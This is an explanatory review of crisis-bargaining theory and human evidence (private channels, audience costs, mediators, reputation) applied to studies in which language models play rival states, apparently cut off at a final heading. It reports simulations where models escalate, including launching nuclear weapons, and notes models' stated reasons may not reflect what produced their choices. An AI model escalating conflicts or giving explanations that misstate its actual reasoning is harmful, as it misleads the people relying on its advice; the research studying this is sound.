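# Which Crisis-Bargaining Institutions Change How Language Models Escalate

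## Crisis bargaining, and how a language model is made to play it

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states over a disputed good, such as territory, when each side can resort to force. Political scientists have long studied it through mathematical models and historical cases, and sometimes through laboratory experiments with human players. More recently, researchers have put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of the rival states and counted how often they escalate, or move to a more severe form of conflict. Some of these experiments add an institution, meaning a rule, channel, third party or penalty that changes what the players can say, know, commit to or lose. The question is which of these institutions, if any, make language models escalate less.

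In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Games between models are evidence about how models behave, and Panda and Reddie (2026), specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, warn in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* against reading them as evidence about human leaders. That warning seems right, but the theory of human conflict is still useful here because it supplies the institutions and the reasons to expect them to have an effect.

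### Why war is a puzzle

Both sides lose something in a war, even the winner. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two sides that know this do not agree beforehand on a division that would spare them the loss.

Take two states, A and B, and a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4. War costs A 0.10 of the prize and costs B 0.15. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A prefers any share above 0.50 to war. B prefers any share above 0.25, which leaves A less than 0.75. Both states therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 to war.

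Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's cost of fighting, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result needs only modest assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible.

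One of Fearon's explanations for why bargaining fails is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight over. A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that war would cost B 0.15 and a 20 percent chance that it would cost only 0.05. Either kind of B accepts a demand of just under 0.65. Only the B with the higher cost accepts a demand of just under 0.75, but that demand is worth about 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 to A. A therefore does better by demanding more and running a one-in-five risk of war. Asking B about its costs does not help, because B gets a better offer by claiming the low figure whether or not it is true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German state secretary had predicted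 "some blustering" from St. Petersburg.

Private information about strength can also prevent a settlement. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A demands at least 0.70 and B at least 0.45. Those demands add up to 1.15, but there is only 1 to divide.

Another explanation is the inability to commit. Two states may know everything about each other and still fight, because no authority above them can make them keep a bargain. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if it strikes second. A needs a share of at least 0.65 to leave B alone, while B will leave A alone only if A's share is no more than 0.60. No split satisfies both, even though many splits would be better for both than war. Shifts in power cause the same problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more from its neighbour once it is stronger, so the neighbour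 may prefer to fight while it still can.

Fearon finds his remaining explanation, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but states can usually pay each other off, link one issue to another, or take turns. They could even draw lots. In the example above, a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, so both would expect to do better than by fighting. But the loser can still fight after the draw. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues on such grounds that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

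### What the institutions are supposed to repair

Four institutions recur in the experiments with language models: a message channel, a mediator, an audience cost and reputation.

A communication channel is the obvious remedy for missing information. It may be private, with messages visible only to the two rivals, or public, with messages visible to third parties too. In most experiments the messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one carries no penalty and binds nobody, so the rivals still have a motive to lie. A facilitating mediator also addresses missing information, by relaying messages and proposing terms, but cannot enforce those terms.

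An audience cost is the penalty a leader pays at home for making a public threat and then backing down. It is meant to turn the threat into a costly signal, which a bluffer would be unwilling to copy. Fearon points out that costly signals can raise the risk of war, because the actions that convince a rival also make retreat harder. An audience cost could therefore work as designed and still increase escalation.

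The commitment problem needs a different remedy, such as a delegated mediator. The mediator uses a rule known in advance to choose moves for players who hand their decision to it, so those players can no longer launch a surprise attack. Reputation, which is what others infer about a player from its past conduct, affects both failures. A player's record is harder to fake than a statement, and a player who breaks a promise may find no partners later. But a leader who worries about looking weak to onlookers may fight over something small, and some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam that way.

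Better information does not calm every crisis. Powell's counterexample is Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, so a perfect communication channel would only have made it certain sooner.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

Many experiments drop the divisible prize and give each player two moves. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), as shown below. The first number in each cell is player A's.

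| | B does nothing | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A does nothing** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B does nothing, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by doing nothing. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by doing nothing. A therefore prefers to attack whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both attack and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by doing nothing.

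A security dilemma is the broader situation in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but fears that the other will strike first. The name reflects the fact that what one state does to protect itself can make its neighbour less safe. The prisoner's dilemma is a harsh version of it. In a milder version, called the stag hunt, the 4 and the 3 change places, so each player likes peace best and attacks only if it expects an attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists the expectation that the other side will cooperate as one of the conditions that make cooperation more likely, and in a stag hunt that expectation is all the players need. Fearon thinks that communication would easily solve such a game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the listener does better by attacking even if it believes the other side's promise of restraint.

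It therefore matters which game a model is playing, but this is less clear than the table suggests. Chupilkin's game lasts for an unknown number of periods and ends at the first attack. His prompt ranks the outcomes but does not specify whether payoffs add up across periods. If a model treats them as cumulative, a long peace is worth more than one successful attack, and the game is close to a stag hunt. If it treats the ranking as final, the game is a plain prisoner's dilemma. A message channel is much more likely to help keep the peace under the first reading.

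### How a language model plays

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, note that crises have no "natural" form that fixes who makes proposals, when a state may attack or where a mediator fits in, and that the predictions of formal models often depend on such details. Researchers who simulate crises with language models have to make the same choices when they write the program.

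The program begins with a prompt, a text that gives the model its role and the rules. In Chupilkin's prompt, which is a few lines long, the model is one of two agents, chooses to attack or do nothing, and is given a ranking of the outcomes. Rivera and colleagues assign eight fictional nations to eight copies of one model, give each nation a history and goals, and state that its actions will have real consequences. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, goes further, with biographies of the leaders of two nuclear powers. One leader is cautious and worried about his image, and the other is fond of dramatic gestures.

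The models in these games do not retain earlier turns, so the program adds a history to each new prompt. Chupilkin's players see only their own earlier moves, messages and reasoning, although any player that reaches period 2 can infer that the other side did not attack. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, a separate language model summarises each day's events for all the nations. Payne's players receive a panel that shows the rival's declared intentions over the last five turns beside its actions. This panel is already an institution because it records past conduct.

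Most designs give the model a fixed list of moves, with two options in Chupilkin's game, 27 in Rivera and colleagues', and 30 in Payne's. A list makes moves easy to count, but it also puts every violent option in front of the model on every turn. The alternative is free text, which a referee has to interpret. Players may alternate turns, so that one side reacts to what the other has done, or move simultaneously, so that each has to guess what the other will do. Chupilkin, Payne, and Rivera and colleagues all chose simultaneous moves. In Chupilkin's and Payne's games, a player submits its message together with its move, so the rival reads the message only on the following turn, too late for it to prevent an attack on the current one.

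Finally, the program stores the model's stated reasons. Researchers value these logs because human players seldom leave any, but the model generates its reasons like any other text, and they may not reflect what produced the choice. Studies also differ in when they ask for the reasoning. Rivera and colleagues ask for it before the actions, while Chupilkin's prompt lists the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that fills in the fields in order explains a choice it has already written down.

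### Three ways to count escalation

The simplest measure is the share of games that end in attack. Chupilkin counts a game as a war if at least one player attacks in any period. This measure is easy to compare across experiments, but it counts a border raid the same as an all-out assault. It also rises with the number of players, even if each player behaves the same way. If each player attacked independently with probability 0.3, war would break out in 51 percent of two-player games and 66 percent of three-player games.

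An escalation score adds up a player's actions, weighted by severity. In the early example by Rivera and colleagues, a de-escalatory action counts −2, an ordinary one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. Offsetting one nuclear strike therefore takes thirty de-escalatory actions, or ten days of them at the limit of three actions per nation per day. A nuclear strike also scores the same as fifteen acts of posturing, so two simulations with the same average score can involve very different events. The weights are a judgement, and the researchers recalculated their results with two other sets.

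Other studies record the rung that a player reaches on a ladder of actions, an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose own ladder had 44 rungs. Payne's has 30, with values from −95 for complete surrender through 0 for a return to the starting positions to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Payne shows the models the descriptions of the rungs but not the numbers. The values are very unevenly spaced, with all-out conventional war at 100 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. An average over many turns therefore mostly reflects the nuclear ones, and the highest rung reached is often easier to interpret. In Payne's game, the side that acts on the higher rung also generally gains territory, so a model may climb the ladder simply to win.

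### Switching one feature at a time

A high level of escalation does not by itself show what caused it. Panda and Reddie suspect the training text, which contains far more writing on threats and resolve than on how to back down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the objectives of the game. In their wargame, the models found ways out of the crisis until one side was explicitly ordered to settle the dispute on its terms, and then nuclear weapons were launched. They ran only a few games, however, and their set-up differed from Payne's in two ways. The models wrote their moves as free text instead of choosing from a menu, and they had no assigned goals. League and Dawson say they do not know which change accounts for the difference between their results and his.

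The standard experimental solution is to run a baseline without the feature and a treatment with it, keep everything else the same, and repeat both often enough to separate the effect from chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version across four models and changed one thing per version. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) applies the same method to the language of the prompt. The study used nine pre-written rounds of escalating history and let the model decide only the tenth, so that differences in earlier play could not affect the result.

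By this standard, some of the best-known simulations cannot show whether institutions change how models escalate. Rivera and colleagues let nations send messages in every run, and Payne built declared intentions and the record of past conduct into every game, so neither study shows how the models would have behaved without those features.

Even a clean comparison can't show that an institution reduces attacks if the model never attacks in the baseline, as with Anthropic's Sonnet in Chupilkin's game. The prompt also has to describe a message channel in words, which may nudge a model towards cooperation before anyone has sent a message. Chupilkin's design partly addresses this problem by having the models write a message in every version of the game but letting the other player read it only in the communication version.

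## What formal models of war predict for channels, mediators, public threats and reputation

A message changes what a rival does only if the rival has some reason to believe it. Much of the formal theory of crisis bargaining is about where that reason could come from when both players are rational and self-interested. Language models may not play that way, but the theory still gives a definite prediction for each institution, and often a condition under which the institution should make matters worse.

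### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that free messages can carry information when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. In their standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decision-maker has to guess it. The decision-maker wants to be exactly right, while the adviser wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The decision-maker can't trust a precise report, because the adviser would inflate it. But the adviser can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the decision-maker then guesses the midpoint of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. An adviser who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no reason to lie. If the adviser wants the guess to be too high by 0.25 or more, messages carry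 no information.

Rivals in a crisis have few interests in common. Both strong and weak states would say "we will fight", so a sensible rival ignores the statement.

Fey and Ramsay turn this intuition into results that hold for every possible negotiating procedure. They use the economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle. Under this theorem, any outcome that a procedure produces among self-interested players can also be produced by a much simpler procedure, in which each side reports its private information once and has no reason to lie. So to prove that no negotiation can achieve something, it is enough to prove that no truthful procedure of this kind can.

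Suppose first that the two sides are unsure only about each other's costs of war, and both know that A would win with probability 0.6. A third party can always secure peace by proposing 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both will accept, because fighting would bring each the same share on average, minus the costs. But Fey and Ramsay show that if costs can be as low as zero, every procedure that never ends in war must give each side that same average share, whatever its costs. If a state could get more by claiming low costs, a state with high costs would make the same claim, because doing so would carry no risk of war. A state can therefore get a larger share for having low costs only if negotiations sometimes end in war.

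Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each side is equally likely to be weak or strong, equally matched sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8. A strong side then expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. A procedure that always prevents war must offer every state enough to satisfy a strong one, because weak states can pose as strong. Two shares of 0.65 add up to 1.30 times the prize, although each side will accept less than 0.65 to avoid the costs of war. If the two sides' costs add up to less than 0.30, no procedure based on voluntary agreement can rule out war. An outsider could still do so by paying the difference, which would be a tenth of the prize if joint costs were 0.20.

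Messages can also be about intentions. In a game like Chupilkin's, where the prompt gives both players the same ranking of outcomes, players have no hidden strength to report, so they can only talk about what they intend to do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, ask whether a speaker would want to keep a promise that the listener believed, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. A promise of restraint in a single prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In the stag hunt, where peace is each player's best outcome, the speaker would want to keep the promise. But a player that planned to attack would make the same promise, because attacking a passive rival is worth 3 and a mutual attack only 2. This objection, from the economist Robert Aumann, weakens Fearon's view that communication would easily solve such a game. Farrell and Rabin take the objection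 seriously but still expect talk to help.

### Public threats

A leader who cannot prove a willingness to fight may be able to create that willingness. Fearon argued this in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), using a model in which two states try to outlast each other while backing down becomes more damaging.

Suppose war is worth −0.2 to a leader and a quiet retreat is worth 0. The leader will retreat if the rival stands firm, and the rival knows this, so a threat achieves nothing. Now suppose the leader makes the threat on television, and the domestic penalty for backing down lowers the value of retreat to −0.3. War is still worth −0.2, so the leader will fight if the rival stands firm. A rival that would rather give way than go to war now gives way, and the leader gets the prize without fighting or incurring the penalty.

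But suppose the rival is in the same position and has also made a threat on television. Each leader now gets −0.2 from fighting and −0.3 from backing down, so both fight, even though a quiet retreat by both would have left them at 0. Neither has misjudged the other. The penalty that made each threat believable also makes backing down worse than fighting. A leader who hears the rival's threat before making one can still keep quiet, but simulations in which both sides move simultaneously remove that safeguard.

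A smaller audience cost can make bluffing worthwhile. If the cost is 0.1, backing down is worth −0.1, which is still better than war, so the leader will back down if the rival stands firm. If a successful threat is worth 0.3, bluffing has a positive expected value whenever the rival gives way more than one time in four.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon calls the public threat "tying hands" and compares it with "sinking costs", or paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. A leader who sinks costs loses the money whatever happens next, while one who ties hands loses nothing if the threat works. In his model, tying hands gives leaders a higher payoff on average, but it can also lock them into a war. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to leaders who can create only a limited audience cost.

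In their model, a challenger wants something that a defender holds, and the defender may be resolute or irresolute. With the values from one of their illustrations, a defender that is sure to fight deters 40 percent of challengers, and the prize is worth 0.8 to an irresolute defender. Passing for resolute would therefore be worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to an irresolute defender. If resolute defenders sink costs of 0.32, irresolute ones have no reason to copy them. War breaks out only when one of the other 60 percent of challengers meets a resolute defender, which happens 30 percent of the time if the two kinds of defender are equally likely.

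If defenders have to rely on audience costs and can create a cost of at most 0.1, irresolute defenders bluff, because they would risk losing that little for a chance of keeping the prize. Challengers know that the threat may be empty, and only 11 percent of them stay away. Half of those who attack meet a resolute defender, and the risk of war rises to 44 percent. An audience cost of about 0.53 would end the bluffing and bring the risk back down to 30 percent.

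Very large audience costs can also lead to more war. In another of their illustrations, a defender that is sure to fight deters two-thirds of challengers. Even an irresolute defender will therefore tie its hands if it can create an audience cost of 1.02 or more. It then has to fight the remaining third of challengers, to whom it would otherwise have conceded. If resolute and irresolute defenders are equally likely, the risk of war is 33 percent, compared with 17 percent under sunk costs.

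Sawada and colleagues also show that a greater capacity to create audience costs can harm the defender. In the earlier illustration, a defender certain to fight deters 40 percent of challengers. If nine in ten defenders are resolute, every defender makes the strongest threat available, because a weaker one would suggest a lack of resolve. The challenger therefore learns nothing from the threat, and about 69 percent of challengers attack whether the largest possible audience cost is 0.1 or 0.3. Raising the maximum from 0.1 to 0.3 only means that a bluffer who backs down suffers three times the audience cost.

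Sawada and colleagues propose that a state commit in advance, before it knows how much it will care about the dispute, to a rule that fixes which costly signals it will send. A law or an automated system could carry out the rule. The signal then doesn't need to be expensive enough to deter imitators, so the cheapest visible action is enough. If the state is likely to be resolute, the best rule has it spend money only when it is irresolute, which reverses the usual meaning of the signal. The risk of war is the same as with ordinary sunk costs, because the state remains free not to fight. However, it is hard to imagine a government following a rule that reveals its own weakness, and they leave imperfect commitment to future work.

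Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, argues that leaders can often do as well with a private threat as with a public one, because the target of a threat has a domestic audience too. Suppose the target gets 0.3 if it stands firm against a bluff, −0.2 if war follows, and 0 if it gives way quietly. It will give way once it thinks the threat is more than 60 percent likely to be real. If the threat is public and the domestic reaction to giving way lowers the target's payoff by 0.1, it will hold out until it is 80 percent sure. If the reduction is 0.3, it will fight even when it is certain that the threat is real. A private threat is less believable than a public one, but it is easier to give in to, and the leader who made it can also retreat without an audience.

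### Mediators

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a facilitating mediator who has no army, money or information of her own. A simple numerical example shows how much she can still do.

Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each has a 40 percent chance of being strong and knows only its own strength. War destroys a fifth of the prize. Evenly matched sides each expect 0.4 from a war, while a strong side expects 0.6 against a weak one, which expects 0.2. If the two sides simply state their demands, the most peaceful outcome is for strong sides to ask for 0.6 and weak sides for 0.4. Two strong sides then always fight, so war breaks out in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of disputes.

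If the sides can tell each other how strong they are before they bargain, two strong sides can sometimes agree on an equal split. They can't always do so, because weak sides will be honest only if two sides that both claim to be strong might go to war. Cheap talk therefore carries information here only because the talks can fail. In this example, two strong sides can settle one time in six, which lowers the risk of war to 13 percent.

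A mediator who hears each side in private can reduce the risk of war to 10 percent. If both sides are weak, she proposes an equal split. If one is strong and the other weak, she proposes 0.6 for the strong side and 0.4 for the weak one three times out of four, and an equal split otherwise. If both are strong, she proposes an equal split three times out of eight and otherwise walks away, which leads to war. A strong side that is offered half the prize therefore cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. The two are equally likely, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, no more than the offer. If it knew that the rival was weak, it would fight, because fighting would then be worth 0.6.

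Confidentiality also makes a weak side more willing to tell the truth. A weak side that admits its weakness to the mediator still has some chance of getting half the prize from a strong rival, a chance it would lose by telling the rival directly. Fewer wars are therefore needed to keep weak sides honest when there is a mediator.

Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator is as effective as an arbitrator with the power to impose terms throughout their model. In this example, the arbitrator would give a strong side 0.575 against a weak one, which is also what the mediator's mixture of proposals gives it on average.

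Mediation's advantage over direct talks depends on the mediator being willing to walk away. If she always looked for a settlement, weak sides could claim to be strong without risk, and Hörner and colleagues warn that mediation might then be no better. The advantage also depends on what the two sides are unsure about. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for private mediation in a separate model, which Hörner and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty there being about the costs of war. Unlike learning a rival's strength, learning its costs does not change what a state expects from fighting it.

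*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) shows that a mediator who must prevent war in every case has no way to punish a lie, even when leaders face audience costs. Leaders therefore say whatever brings them the best settlement after any penalty at home. The mediator can guarantee peace only if the prize is large enough to satisfy both sides at once, even when each is as strong as it could be. This condition is harder to meet if leaders bear less of the cost of war than their citizens do.

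Some mediators do have information of their own, but the parties may not believe them. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, considers a mediator who urges one side to concede because the other will fight. Such advice can be valuable. Kydd notes that Argentina would presumably not have started the Falklands crisis if it had known that Britain would fight. But a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war would give this warning even if it were false, so the listener has reason to ignore it. A mediator biased towards the listener can be more credible, because such a mediator wants the listener to get as much as possible and would recommend a concession only if the alternative were war.

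Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) models a problem closer to the security dilemma, in which a mediator tries to convince each side that the other can be trusted. A mediator who is biased towards one side fails at this, and so does one who cares only about cooperation. To be credible in a single encounter, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not be too averse to conflict. Over several encounters, wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can also help.

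All of these models start with an existing dispute. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017) add an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to arm. In the example above, suppose that arming lowers a side's payoff by 0.06. Without talks, each side arms with probability 0.4, the rate at which arming and not arming give the same expected payoff. An armed side then faces a 40 percent risk of war, which keeps both sides from always arming.

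Suppose direct talks now settle one in ten of the disputes between two armed sides. Arming becomes more attractive, so both sides arm more often, until an armed side's risk of war is back at 40 percent. Each side then arms with probability 0.444, and war breaks out in 0.444 × 0.4 = 17.8 percent of disputes, up from 16 percent. War is more common overall, even though any given dispute between armed sides is less likely to lead to it. Meirowitz and colleagues prove this for arming costs that are neither very low nor very high.

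Mediation has the opposite effect on arming in their model, because a good mediator gives weak sides better terms, which makes staying weak less of a disadvantage. In the example, arming falls to 36 percent and war to 11 percent. The risk of war is slightly higher than the earlier 10 percent because strong sides are now rarer, which makes bluffing more tempting and forces the mediator to walk away more often. A simulation that fixes each state's forces at the outset cannot show these effects.

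A delegated mediator addresses players' inability to commit. Suppose the outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the mediator does not attack if both players delegate but attacks for a player who delegates alone. A player whose rival delegates gets 3 by delegating too and at most 2 by acting alone. If the rival does not delegate, a player still loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator makes the attack the player would have made anyway. Two rational players can therefore keep the peace even though neither could trust the other's promise not to attack.

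The arrangement requires that neither player can take back the decision it has delegated to the mediator. Fey and Ramsay, and Hörner and colleagues, exclude such binding arrangements, which sovereign states cannot enforce. In a game between language models, a few lines of code can enforce them. But if a peaceful player is not fully rational and fails to delegate, the mediator will attack it.

### Reputation

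Reputation can affect behaviour only if others learn what a player did and the player expects to meet them again. If we treat the ranking from 4 to 1 as payoffs in each round, and assume that a player that attacks once will be at war in every later round, an attack gains the player 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses it 1 in each later round (2 instead of 3). Restraint is then worthwhile if the player expects at least one more round on average, so the chance of another round has to be at least one half. If only half of its later rivals learn about the attack, the chance has to be at least two-thirds. A game like Chupilkin's, which ends at the first attack, has no later rounds in which the attacker could be worse off for having attacked.

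A reputation for honesty can make cheap talk credible, because a leader who will need to be believed in a serious crisis has a reason not to bluff in a minor one.

By the same logic, toughness can be the better choice. For the leader described earlier, war is worth −0.2 and a quiet retreat 0. If three other rivals are watching, and each will extract a concession worth 0.1 after a retreat but not after a fight, retreating is worth −0.3. The leader therefore goes to war over something that would not otherwise be worth a war. The rivals have the same effect as the television audience above, except that the leader never chose to involve them.

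Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about a firm's preferences can be enough to make it fight for its reputation. In their example, a firm faces a series of competitors and would rather share the market with each than fight a price war. If the competitors think there is even a small chance that the firm likes to fight, it will fight the early ones to keep the later ones unsure. It becomes less willing to fight towards the end, when few competitors are left to deter.

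A visible record can therefore lead to more restraint or to less, depending on what onlookers conclude from it. An actor has reason not to attack if onlookers are looking for reliable partners, but reason not to concede if they are looking for someone to exploit. A bare list of past attacks makes the inference harder because it does not show whether the attacker was provoked.

The table gives the predictions for rational players.

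| Institution | Failure it repairs | Expected effect | When it fails or backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for cheap talk | Missing information, doubt about intentions | Small for claims about strength; larger if both sides already like peace best | Sides that expect direct talks arm more beforehand |
| Private threat | Missing information | The target can give way without a penalty at home | Bluffing is so cheap that the target ignores the threat |
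| Audience cost | Missing information, inability to commit to fighting | One side's threat becomes believable and the other gives way | Both sides make threats, or the cost is too small to stop bluffing |
| Sunk cost | Missing information | Resolute states stand out and irresolute ones stay free to concede | The sender pays even if the signal works, and some challengers attack anyway |
| Facilitating mediator | Missing information, motive to lie | Less war than direct talks if strength is uncertain | The mediator reveals what she hears or cannot walk away |
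| Delegated mediator | Inability to commit to peace | Peace even in a single prisoner's dilemma | Players can take their decision back, or a peaceful player does not delegate |
| Reputation | Missing information, inability to commit | Restraint, if an attack costs the player later cooperation | Onlookers treat a concession as weakness |

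## What real crises and experiments with people show

Because nobody can rerun a historical crisis with one institution removed, the evidence about people comes from archives and datasets of past crises, and from surveys and laboratory games. Archives record real decisions but seldom show what caused them. Experiments can isolate a cause, but their participants are usually students or members of the public with little at stake.

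### Private channels

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of a private channel that made a concession possible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US president, John F. Kennedy, demanded that he remove them. Khrushchev publicly agreed to do so in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. An open trade would have looked to American voters and NATO allies like giving in to a threat. Kennedy avoided this by keeping the promise about Turkey secret, which fits Kurizaki's argument that leaders find it easier to give way in private.

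Kennedy's secret promise may not have ended the crisis. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, note the common belief that it persuaded Khrushchev to back down, but they also cite the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who think he had already decided to do so when he heard that Kennedy had accepted the trade.

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link for written messages, which made communication faster. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had been writing to each other privately since the autumn of 1961. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) quotes an early letter in which Kennedy insists on keeping the correspondence "wholly private" so that it can be free of Cold War polemics. The 1962 settlement is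 evidence for private messages rather than the hotline, which did not exist yet, and nobody knows how later crises would have gone without it.

Katagiri and Min looked for more systematic evidence in the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Khrushchev twice issued ultimatums over the Western presence in West Berlin. They wanted to know which Soviet signals convinced the White House that the Soviet Union was willing to use force. They collected more than 18,000 documents: 3,977 from the State Department, mostly cables reporting private conversations; 10,715 translations of public statements; and 3,726 internal White House papers. They split these into passages of about 300 words, labelled 1,909 by hand, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force. From newspaper reports they added 91 hostile acts. In 81 of them, Soviet or East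 German forces held up military convoys and transports.

They then compared the signals with the number of White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week. The table shows how much that number rose after one additional signal, as a percentage of the average. The statements come from senior Soviet officials, and the ranges cover estimates with and without control variables.

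| One additional signal | Short-term rise | Long-term rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

In the simplest version of audience cost theory, public threats should be the most credible signals and private ones the least. Katagiri and Min attribute the opposite ranking to noise. A government's public statements have to address several audiences at once, so they vary more and are harder for a rival to interpret. Public actions can be ambiguous too. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show resolve to Moscow. Many Soviet leaders concluded that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

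The finding that actions count for more than words seems fairly secure, but the gap between private and public words is less certain. The estimate for public threats by senior officials is so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. American diplomats also chose which private statements to report, while the public ones came from a service that tried to record everything. The most dangerous period, from June to November 1961, covers too few weeks for Katagiri and Min to estimate the effects separately.

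They measured whether the White House believed Soviet threats, not whether the crisis became less dangerous. This distinction matters because a private channel can carry a concession, as in 1962, or a threat that the other side takes seriously.

### Cheap talk in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter tested whether a free threat deters anyone when the two sides want opposite things. They used a version of the game that Kreps and Wilson analysed, in which one defender faces a series of challengers. A third of the defenders were strong, meaning they earned more by fighting than by conceding. The rest were weak and earned 160 points for conceding but 70 for fighting. Challengers did not know which kind they faced, but could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

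Sixteen people played as challengers and sixteen as defenders. Each defender met eight challengers in turn, and the group played this sequence five times without messages. Tingley and Walter then added a message in which the defender told the next challenger whether it would fight. Only that challenger saw the message, so a defender could bluff without later challengers finding out.

Only 38 percent of first-round challengers went ahead after a threat, compared with 83 percent when there were no messages. In theory the message should change nothing, because a weak defender has as much reason to threaten as a strong one. Defenders did threaten in 91 percent of cases. The 38 percent excludes challengers whose defenders said they would not fight. If those defenders made up 9 percent of first-round defenders and all of them were challenged, the overall rate with messages would still be only about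 44 percent.

Threats stopped deterring challengers after the second round, once there was a record of what the defender had done. In the second round, if the first challenger had stayed out, the second knew nothing about the defender. It then challenged 100 percent of the time without messages and 52 percent of the time after a threat. If the defender had already fought the first challenger, the rates were 26 percent and 12 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

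Threats also seemed to affect the people who made them. Weak defenders were, on average, 16 percentage points more likely to fight in the first round if they could send a threat. Among defenders who had already backed down once, the share willing to fight rose from under 3 percent to 17 percent. Tingley and Walter suggest that some people dislike lying or want to be consistent, and that a threat may show that the sender understands the game. A threat has opposing effects on escalation, making a challenge less likely but a fight more likely if the challenge comes anyway.

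The rounds with messages always came last, so practice could explain some of the change. Tingley and Walter reply that challengers' behaviour hardly changed over the five sequences without messages, so practice is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop in challenges. This argument is less convincing for defenders, because weak defenders in their other experiment, described below, did learn to fight more in the first round.

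In the earlier experiments that Tingley and Walter review, the effect of talk depended on the game. Majeski and Fricks (1995) found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when they could talk first. In bargaining games where one side had private information, talk had little effect, or lies worked for a while before the other side punished them. Evidence from real conflicts is also mixed. In a study of disputes between 1816 and 1993, the political scientist Anne Sartori found that verbal diplomacy could change an adversary's mind, but only if the speaker had previously established its credibility by using force. Another study found that negotiations in civil wars were more likely to fail when one side had sent hostile messages that required no sacrifice.

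Tingley and Walter's challengers read the threat before they moved, while Chupilkin's players read a message only after they moved, which matters for comparisons with language models.

### Voters and empty threats

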